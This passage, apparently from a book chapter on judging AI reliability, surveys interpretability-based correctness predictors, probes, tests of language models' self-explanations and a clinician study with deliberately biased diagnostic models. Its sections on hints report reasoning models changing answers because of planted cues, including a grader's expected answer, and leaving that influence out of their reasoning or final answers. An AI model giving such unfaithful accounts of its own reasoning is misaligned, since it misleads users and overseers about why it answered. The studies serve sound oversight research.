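answer = "yes" if P and Q are both true, otherwise "no"

This program is a high-level causal model, a short account of the steps that lead from the question to the answer. A neural network is also a causal model, but with an enormous number of variables. Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly describes the structure of a larger one. For the program to describe Llama correctly, the two must give the same answers, and something inside Llama must correspond to P, so that changing it changes Llama's answer just as changing P would change the program's.

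Researchers test this by copying an internal value from one question, the source, into another, the base. Suppose the base question is whether $6 lies between $8 and $12. P is false and Q is true, so the answer is no. The source question is whether $5.20 lies between $3.50 and $7. P and Q are both true, so the answer is yes. The researchers run Llama on both questions, copy the value of P from the source run into the base run at one layer (a stage of the network), and let the base run continue. If they have copied only P, then P and Q are now both true in the base run, and Llama should wrongly answer that $6 lies between $8 and $12. If it does, that is evidence that they have found P.

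No single number inside Llama holds P. It is spread over many of the activations, and a method called distributed alignment search learns which combination of them to copy. The swap is

new state = base + Π(source − base)

where base and source are the activations for the two questions, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the learned directions. Suppose there were only two activations and one learned direction, (0.6, 0.8). A base of (5, 5) has a value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along that direction, and a source of (5, 0) has a value of 3. The swap changes the base to (2.6, 1.8), which has a value of 3 along the learned direction and is otherwise the same as before.

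The search adjusts the directions to maximize the share of swaps that give the answer the high-level model predicts. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In Llama, the best place to look for both variables was in the activations for the whole-number part of the item's price, at layers 8 to 10 for P and 11 to 12 for Q. If P is false, Llama seems to answer no without checking Q.

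### Scoring an unfamiliar question

Counterfactual simulation applies the same swap to a question whose answer nobody has checked. The researchers copy the value of P from a question about pounds into dollar questions that Llama has answered correctly, which they call verified examples. If Llama still computes P in the usual place and the usual form, the copied value should work in the dollar questions as well as their own values did. If the unfamiliar sign has disrupted the computation, the answers will be erratic. The score is

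score = (1/k) × Σ [answer after the swap = expected answer]

Here k is the number of verified examples, and the bracket is 1 when the answer matches and 0 when it doesn't. If 18 of 20 swaps give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. The researchers do the same for Q.

The score estimates how strongly the variable determines the answer, whatever else is in the question:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

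Y is the answer, V is the variable, and B is the background, such as the wording or the currency. Each verified example supplies a different background. A second version of the score uses the probability Llama gives to the first words of the expected answer instead of reading yes or no.

Value probing is cheaper because it needs no swaps on the new question. The researchers train a simple classifier on the verified examples to read the variable's value from the learned directions. The score for a new question is the probability of the likeliest value:

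score = max over v of P(V = v | activations)

If the classifier gives P a 97% chance of being true, the score is 0.97. If it gives a 55% chance, the score is 0.55, which suggests that Llama's internal state lies near the border between true and false. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be scarce when a model is good at its task.

### Five tasks under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues compared three families of predictors. Output probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Ordinary probes are linear classifiers trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the model's activations, usually at the end of the prompt, without considering what those activations do. Causal features are the ones that counterfactual simulation and value probing use.

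The table gives AUROC on familiar questions and then under one shift for each task. For methods with several versions, it shows the best one's result.

| Task, and the shift | Output probabilities | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price between the bounds? (£ for $) | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Which of two names is not repeated? (names in Chinese) | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
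| Which country is the city in? (example cities all from one country) | 0.84, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (a distracting extra option) | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Obeying an order not to discuss Harry Potter (reworded question) | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.77 |

Each of the five tasks had two shifts, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. Huang and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods under shift by an average of 13.84%, by which they appear to mean points of AUROC. The best earlier method averages 0.72 over the ten shifts, so counterfactual simulation would average about 0.86.

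Good results on familiar questions can mislead. The ordinary probe was the best of the four predictors on dollar prices but little better than guessing on pounds. Many internal features accompany right answers to dollar questions, but the researchers found that very few still do after a shift in the questions. Those few were mostly the features that changed the answer when altered.

Output probabilities scored highest in one of the ten comparisons, the one with longer passages from Harry Potter, where they scored 0.93 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86. But that version of output probabilities, which uses only the words that carry the answer, scored 0.49 on the reworded question, so a user would have had to guess which version to trust. Counterfactual simulation has a milder form of the same problem. The version based on the first words of the answer scored only 0.62 on pounds. The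 0.86 came from the version that reads out yes or no, which requires knowing how to find the answer in the text.

On the exam questions, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than output probabilities before the shift and only slightly better with the distracting option. These questions cover subjects from law to algebra, and their solutions share only the step of choosing a lettered option. Counterfactual simulation can check that step but not the reasoning specific to each subject.

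### What a high score is worth

The researchers tested every method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUROC does not depend on how rare mistakes are, but what a user can conclude from a score does. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of right answers about pounds and 25% of wrong ones score above some cut-off. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and raises the chance that the answer is right from 91% to 97%. A low score lowers the chance from 91% to only 73%, so most of the answers the test flags would still be right.

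Counterfactual simulation can also miss mistakes, because it detects when a variable is garbled but not when it is clear and false. In the test's basic form, the expected answer after a swap is the one Llama gave to the new question. Suppose Llama misreads £5.20 as £2.50, so the variable clearly represents the price as below the lower bound of £3.50. Copying that value into dollar questions will repeatedly produce "no", as expected, and the wrong answer will get a high score. Huang and colleagues found some internal features that strongly control the answer but hardly predict whether it is right, probably because Llama computes them just as easily when its final answer is wrong.

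A tester can catch such mistakes by taking the expected value from the question instead, which the paper also allows. But anyone who can work out P and Q from the question can answer it without Llama, so the price task is only a demonstration. The method is more useful where people know only some of the steps, as with the cities, because they can check those steps even if they couldn't produce the answer themselves.

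A model's use of its usual mechanism is evidence of competence only if that mechanism is still the right one. None of the ten shifts changed the correct procedure. But if the bounds were in pounds and the item's price in dollars, Llama would need to convert the currency first. A model that skipped the conversion and made its usual comparison would still get a high score, though its answer might well be wrong.

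### Identical test results, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) forecast how a whole model will treat unfamiliar inputs, not whether one answer is right. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in training was properly nested, like (()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore score perfectly on new strings of the same kind either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The two rules give different answers for )(, which has one bracket of each kind but in the wrong order.

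All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely on strings like )(. Counting brackets explains the 66 models that accepted every such string, while 28 models rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 looked only at the first bracket. They can't have relied on that for familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. The separation theorem on sampled tests proved that such models can exist, and these arose from ordinary training.

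The researchers then looked at the models' attention heads, components that set how much the model draws on each position in the input. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, such as the third position in `())(`, from all the others. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later treated the new strings mainly by nesting. About a third of the models that treated the new strings this way had no such head.

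On models left out of the analysis, the presence of such a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85. Knowing only how the researchers had set up the training, such as the number of layers, gave a better prediction (0.95). Examining the heads was most useful when the held-out models came from a training set-up that the predictor had not seen. For those models, the heads still scored 0.73, while knowledge of the set-up scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

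The result was weaker for 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the rival rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The published rates imply that about 45 of the 53 models that mostly followed the correct rule had an attention head focused on the main auxiliary, but so did about 14 of the other 26. Such a head was therefore only about 1.6 times as common in models that mostly followed the correct rule as in the others (a likelihood ratio of about 1.6).

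### A sign that works against the rule it predicts

If a head that tracks nesting predicts the nesting rule, the obvious explanation is that the model uses the head to apply the rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing the heads to attend equally to all positions, which stopped them from tracking anything.

The heads were of two main types. "Violation-detecting" heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule. "Sign-matching" heads attend to those positions only if the string also ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the rest. Both types are more common in models that follow the nesting rule. Flattening the attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less, as expected, but it made models with sign-matching heads follow the rule more, so the sign-matching heads had been working against it.

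The puzzle is slightly less stark than it sounds, because the forecasts relied on how heads behaved on familiar strings, whereas the heads that worked against the nesting rule were those that matched signs on the new strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads behave differently on the two kinds of string. When the researchers instead grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. But the general point still holds, because disabling the heads that predicted the correct rule in the question-forming models made practically no difference.

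Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers but don't suppose that dyeing someone's hair would change the dose they need. A head can likewise be a by-product of learning a rule. It then provides white-box evidence that helps people predict what the model will do, but it doesn't explain how the model does it. It offers no basis for what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, because users still don't know the model's true process.

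Such a forecast holds only as long as the correlation does, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 in unfamiliar training set-ups suggests that the correlation is fairly fragile. Finding the correlation also requires training many similar models and observing how each treats the new inputs. A bank with one loan model has no similar models to compare. Causal tests can mislead too. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. An engineer who disables a component and sees no change on ordinary test data could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the component doesn't matter.

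### Predicting success before the model answers

Ordinary probes need no account of the mechanism, and they can work before a model has produced a single word. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, as each finished reading a question. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

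w = (average for right answers) − (average for wrong answers)

score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Here h stands for the activations for a new question, and m is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means h lies towards the side of the right answers. The method needs little data. A direction learned from 160 trivia questions worked reasonably well, and one learned from 2,560 worked as well as one learned from 48,540.

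A direction in the model's activations learned from trivia questions also predicted whether the model would answer other factual questions correctly. It beat the best alternative method by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, and by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people. The alternatives included assessors trained on the text of the question, which did slightly better on trivia, but their performance dropped much more on the new questions. So the activations contain information about the model's knowledge that the wording of the question doesn't provide.

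Neither the probe nor its rivals could predict success on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same probe beat its rivals by 28 to 39 points on plain sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems that take several steps, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it as a failure to transfer to arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. Its probes, trained on plain sums, read the activations while the model was working and detected errors in individual steps of GSM8K solutions with up to 85% accuracy. Before the first step, the activations may contain little sign of a mistake that the model will make in the fourth.

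The best signal also depends on the kind of question. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes predicted correctness better for mathematics than for logic, even when the test questions resembled the probes' training questions. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compared ways of picking the right answer from several candidates. On reasoning questions, choosing by the model's output probabilities was right 55.1% of the time on average, compared with 59.5% for a linear probe and 73.1% for a method that follows how activations change through the network. On factual questions, the three methods ranked in the opposite order.

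### An independent test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested the methods from the price task on a more realistic task. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then gave a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. They used the predictors to identify which verdicts to trust.

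For Qwen, the causal methods helped when the predictors were trained on one programming language and tested on another. Value probing scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for output probabilities. Counterfactual simulation did no better than value probing and needed 16 extra runs for each program. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal method. When Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on competition puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, every predictor that used Qwen's activations scored between 0.45 and 0.49, which is worse than guessing.

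Much of the success came from recognising hard problems. Qwen's trained predictors all scored about 0.62 after a change of language when they had to compare verdicts on different programs for the *same* problem. The same pooling problem affected the language model forecasts. In a related test of predicting whether Qwen's programs were correct, a probe that had seen only the problem did as well on familiar languages as one that had also seen the program.

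Campos and colleagues also found that locating a variable doesn't guarantee a useful predictor. In some layers of gpt-oss, more than 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, but value probing in those layers did no better than with randomly chosen directions. Huang and colleagues had found that success at swapping and success at prediction usually rise together, except where swaps almost always work.

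The high-level model in this test was also very simple. Its only variable was the verdict, and it did not describe how a model should judge a program. The test could therefore show that Qwen had clearly settled on "yes", but not that it had done so by checking the code soundly. A description of such a check would have to list the steps for recognising a correct program, and nobody has written one that covers programs in general.

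Entrants face a more demanding task in a competition now under way, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Given a model's correct answer to an olympiad mathematics problem, they must predict from the model's internals whether it would still be right if, for example, the triangle in the problem had sides of different lengths. In early trials on a small model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on confidence signals 69%, where guessing would score 50%. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 points, and the organisers plan to publish the final results in December 2026. The organisers determine which answers are robust by changing the numbers in the problem and running the model again. Anyone who can do that for their own problem has better evidence than either classifier provides.

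### Tasks with no known procedure

Counterfactual simulation needs three things that are often missing. Someone must know at least part of the procedure that solves the task, and the tester must have verified examples to copy values into and access to the model's activations. Most customers of commercial models lack that access, though the developers have it. The search method also assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in the activations, which is not always true.

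The check also takes a lot of computing power, because every new question requires a run for each verified example. Huang and colleagues did not try counterfactual simulation on a model with 70 billion parameters because it would have needed too much.

An AI agent doing an open-ended task fails the first two requirements. The price questions all have the same form and the same two variables, so a value from one can be copied into another. An agent asked to fix a fault in unfamiliar software might read dozens of files, form a guess, test it and start again. No one can list in advance the variables that should determine its next action, and no earlier task has a matching place to copy a value into. A tester could still check a step that recurs, such as the agent's judgement of its own code, but the results from Qwen and gpt-oss suggest that even this check is unreliable when the kind of task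 changes.

Huang and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the method. Software can already propose descriptions of what a part of a network does, which researchers could then test by swapping values. Developers can also give a task more structure. For example, a model that drafts medical records can insert each figure by pointing to a field in the patient's data instead of typing the number. People then know the correct step for inserting a figure, even if they don't know how the model writes the rest of the record.

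## Language models' explanations of their own answers

People who want to know why a language model gave an answer usually ask it. They can do this without access to the model's activations or a list of the steps that solve the task, and the model will explain an answer on any subject. Some explanations come after the answer and justify it. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought.

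Both kinds of explanation are black-box evidence, even though they are about the model's internals. A relevance map or a probe starts from the model's weights or activations, whereas a written explanation has no guaranteed link to the process that produced the answer. Language models learn to explain from text in which people explain human decisions, so a model can give a good account of why a person would choose an answer without describing its own process.

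Reasoning text is more likely to be accurate, because the model uses it when writing the answer. But models don't always need it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that when researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, models could still reach the correct answer. The paper also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside, which limits what the tests can show about a mechanism. Consistency is still useful to know about, because a user who reads an explanation often wants to know what the model will do next.

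### Predicting the answer about penguins

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used this idea to create a test of written explanations called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then uses them to predict its answers to related questions, called counterfactuals.

In their example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The reader infers that it will also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?". If it does, the explanation has helped her predict its behaviour. If it answers no, the explanation has misled her. A question about bats doesn't count either way, because the explanation implies nothing about bats. The score for an explanation is

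precision = correct predictions / related questions that the explanation settles

Suppose a reader sees the explanation "all birds can fly" and predicts that the model will say yes when asked whether sparrows, robins, penguins and ostriches can fly. If the model says yes for sparrows and robins but no for penguins and ostriches, two of the four predictions are right, so the explanation's precision is 50%. Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is the variety of questions for which an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer. "All birds can fly" does this for a wider range of questions than "eagles have strong wings".

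An explanation's precision is separate from the correctness of the model's answer. If an explanation leads the reader to expect the model to say that penguins can fly, it is precise if the model makes that mistake and imprecise if the model correctly says they can't. The test links explainability to predictability, since an explanation scores well only if someone can use it to predict what the model does. But the test covers only the prediction of answers, and a reader needs more than that to predict whether they will be correct. The reader can foresee the mistake about penguins because she already knows that penguins don't fly. A doctor who correctly predicts that a model will diagnose heart disease in her next patient may not know whether the diagnosis will be right.

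GPT-4 failed the test on a question about sandwiches. It said a BLT was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, the precision of its explanations was 81% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The model explanations that Chen and colleagues studied are now old, but their finding about plausibility still matters. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with precision, which is how often the predictions people drew from an explanation matched the model's actual answers. The raters agreed with one another much more (0.38), so noisy ratings can't account for the result. An explanation's plausibility was therefore almost no evidence of its precision (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

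### How much the explanations improve predictions

Precision doesn't account for what the reader could have predicted without the explanation. For example, anyone who has seen the answer about eagles would probably guess yes for sparrows. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave the company. Both questions in each of those pairs came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.

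Five other language models played the reader. They saw the first question and its answer, and predicted the answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Across all the models, this share ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for one of Google's Gemma models. This is the best evidence so far in favour of self-explanations, and it covers far more capable models than earlier work did.

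Most of the benefit, however, doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was statistically clear in all five families, and they take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but such knowledge would account for only 5% to 12% of the gain.

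Explanations help partly because they make the predictor models less likely to expect a change when the answer stays the same. Without explanations, the predictors made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. The stronger predictors made fewer of these mistakes to begin with, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

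How much explanations helped also varied widely by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. On the dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations made predictions considerably worse. Across all subjects, between 6% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The label is a little harsh, because it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation.

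*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a sceptical position paper, objects that tests of this kind overlook randomness. A model's answer and explanation can both change when it is asked the same question again, so a mismatch in a single run doesn't prove that the explanation was false. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect in two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B's most common answers would have had a normalised gain of 78%, while the actual gain was 36%. Randomness therefore explains about a third of that model's shortfall from 100%, and about a seventh of the other's.

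Explanations may help people less than they help predictor models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Language models given the same task improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model, and agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. The volunteers' confidence in their predictions rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

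The volunteers' comments show that they predicted well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict what GPT-4 would say about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the next answer, which led some volunteers to abandon a correct prediction.

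### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another way to test a model's explanation is to add a cue to the question that changes its answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a reasoning model which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly answered the Mississippian culture. When they added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, it switched to Hohokam. In one response, it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it asserted that the Hohokam culture was associated with the temple-mound builders and gave no sign that the professor's opinion had affected its answer.

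Chua and Evans counted only cases where the hint changed the answer, and had another model judge whether the reasoning described the hint's effect. When the hint was a professor's suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. Reasoning models described the influence of other hints less often. When a black square marked the suggested option, three of them acknowledged it between 17% and 35% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", they almost never gave this as the reason for changing their answer.

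Training may be part of the explanation. Developers of ordinary chatbots have mostly used reward models that score the whole response, whereas DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model, and it gave higher scores to responses that left the hint out. (This is indirect evidence, since they had no access to the reward models that developers really use.)

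In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) followed this design in a larger test of 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and were not clearly higher for bigger models.

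DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, so three experiments have given very different figures for it. Young suggests that his hints were blunter than Anthropic's, that the model may have changed, and that his judge counted more responses as acknowledging the hint. The choice of judge does matter. Young scored the same responses in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any matching keyword counted as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models decided the remaining cases.

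| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement (%) | By keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Reasoning that mentions the professor in passing counts as an acknowledgement in the right-hand column but may not in the left-hand one, so no single percentage measures how faithful a model's reasoning is.

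Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions in about 28.6% of answers and about 87.5% of reasoning texts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answer. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

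When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, a reader needs to know which model it is to judge how likely it is that the hint affected the answer. Young measured only how often models left out hints that changed their answers, so assume for illustration that they also leave out 90% of the hints that had no effect. The model with the best record in his test left out about 10% of the hints that changed its answer, so an omission divides the odds that the hint mattered by nine. The model with the worst record left out about 60%, so an omission reduces those odds by only a third.

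Planted hints are artificial, and Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models are influenced by them less often, so the test yields fewer cases. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. By late 2026, reasoning text was still worth reading for what it revealed, but it was a poor basis for ruling anything out. OpenAI reported that September that it had become less informative in GPT-6 Astra.

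### Leaving out a cause and still helping

Explanations often omit a hint that changed the answer, yet they improve predictions for every model that Mayne and colleagues tested. Both findings can hold because the two kinds of experiment vary different things. A hint test is in effect a simulatability test with one related question, which is the same question without the hint. Someone who reads that the Hohokam built the mounds will expect the same answer without the professor's hint, and she will be wrong. The paired questions about patients and employees never add or remove such a hint, so they can't reveal that an explanation left one out.

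The score can fail to reveal that an explanation omits a cause of the model's answers. In a hypothetical case, a model diagnoses heart disease from chest pain and age, but its explanation mentions only chest pain. Among ten similar patients, chest pain alone determines the model's answer for eight, and age changes it for two. A doctor who follows the explanation predicts eight answers correctly. If she would have predicted five correctly without it, the normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 60%.

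The same explanation from the same model can do harm elsewhere. In a clinic where age decides six of the ten answers, the doctor who follows the explanation is right about only four, fewer than the five she would have got right alone. The normalised gain is −20%.

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers even if it names the wrong cause. If a model responds to an employee's junior rank but cites low pay, a reader will usually still predict its answers correctly, because junior employees tend to be badly paid. Mayne and colleagues took their questions from real records to keep them realistic, and real records are full of such correlations. Their score is therefore a good guide to how much an explanation helps with ordinary cases, but a weaker guide to whether it is faithful. The same limitation applied to the attention heads that predicted which rule a model would follow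 but did not help apply it.

Questions that vary the missing cause can reveal the omission. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Nothing in the explanation suggested that the victims' sex might matter. A user could discover this by changing that one detail, as the bank did with its broker input, but this method finds only causes that the user thinks of changing.

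### Confidence stated in words

Users can also ask a model how sure it is, and they may well take the reply as a guide to whether the answer is right. Mayne and colleagues had every model rate its confidence as high, medium or low. They compared the ratings with the true outcomes, where the data included them, and with how much each explanation improved predictions.

| Stated confidence | Answers that were right (%) | Gain in predictors' accuracy (points) |
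|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3 | 11.9 |
| Medium | 58.1 | 10.2 |
| Low | 67.8 | 4.5 |

Accuracy should rise with confidence, but here it did not. A rating of "high" had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The better result for "low" probably means little, because the models chose it only about 2% of the time and the table combines all 18 models. The questions were also hard, since nobody can tell from a few facts about a tumour whether the cancer will return. High confidence is hardly justified when a model is right 57% of the time on such questions. The ratings might be more informative on questions that a model can reliably answer.

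The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging. Explanations given with high confidence improved predictions of the model's answers more than twice as much as those given with low confidence. This pattern held consistently among the leading commercial models but not among the smaller open ones. One possible reason is that a model is more confident when it applies the same simple rule each time, even a bad one. The pump that always delivered 10% too much was also predictable but inaccurate.

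Other signals, including probes of the model's activations on some kinds of question, can separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own words. But a hospital that sees only the words can still test them against its records. It would do better to ask for a percentage than for "high" or "low", because it can check a percentage for calibration. If the model gives 90% confidence for each of 200 diagnoses and about 115 are right, the doctors know how far to discount that figure next time.

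## Clinicians shown an AI system's explanations

An explanation may help someone predict a model's answers without helping them make better decisions. When a doctor receives a diagnosis from an AI system, an explanation improves her decisions only if it makes her more likely to accept right diagnoses or reject wrong ones. A randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations do this.

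### A model that took old age for pneumonia

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. Two cases had no AI prediction, to measure the participants' own accuracy, and six had one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

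Some predictions came from standard models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants (226) also saw the model's saliency map, a heatmap on the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted relevant parts of the lung, while the biased model's highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density.

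Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. Adding the changes reported in The Hospitalist to that baseline gives their accuracy in each condition:

| AI model | Accuracy without heatmaps (%) | Accuracy with heatmaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased models harmed the participants' diagnoses much more than the standard models helped them. Most of the harm was a fall in specificity, meaning that the participants more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

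The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy participants lost when using the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy would have returned to about 73% if the heatmaps had led every participant to ignore those models. Adding heatmaps to a standard model produced an even smaller improvement.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share b of a model's predictions are biased, the model's benefit and harm cancel out when

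(1 − b) × gain from standard predictions = b × loss from biased predictions

Without heatmaps, the gain is 2.9 points and the loss is 11.3, so b is about 20%. With heatmaps, the gain is 4.4 points and the loss is 9.1, so b is about 33%. If these small differences are real, heatmaps may be worth having, but they don't make a biased model safe to use.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the explanations obvious, with the biased models focusing entirely on irrelevant areas, and had expected participants to notice. To discount such a model's prediction, a clinician must notice that the bright areas are irrelevant, know that they mark what influenced the model, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and then diagnose the patient as if she had never seen it. If she fails at any of these steps, the wrong advice may still affect her diagnosis, and the experiment doesn't show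 which step participants failed at. The heatmap can't help her with the last step, because a model that relies on the bones may still be right that an 85-year-old has pneumonia.

The participants answered an online survey, were younger than average and may have understood the heatmaps less well than some other clinicians. Even so, the result is a problem for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Heatmaps gave the participants a chance to do that but did little to protect them.

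Other experiments with image explanations have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. In an older experiment, *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), explanations did not improve accuracy either, and it made little difference whether they were good or bad, which suggests people were not using the information in them.

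### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The idea goes back to studies of early computer-based decision aids. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, these studies found that people trusted the advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. The *JAMA* participants seem to have made the same mistake. But accepting advice is often right, so researchers need to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

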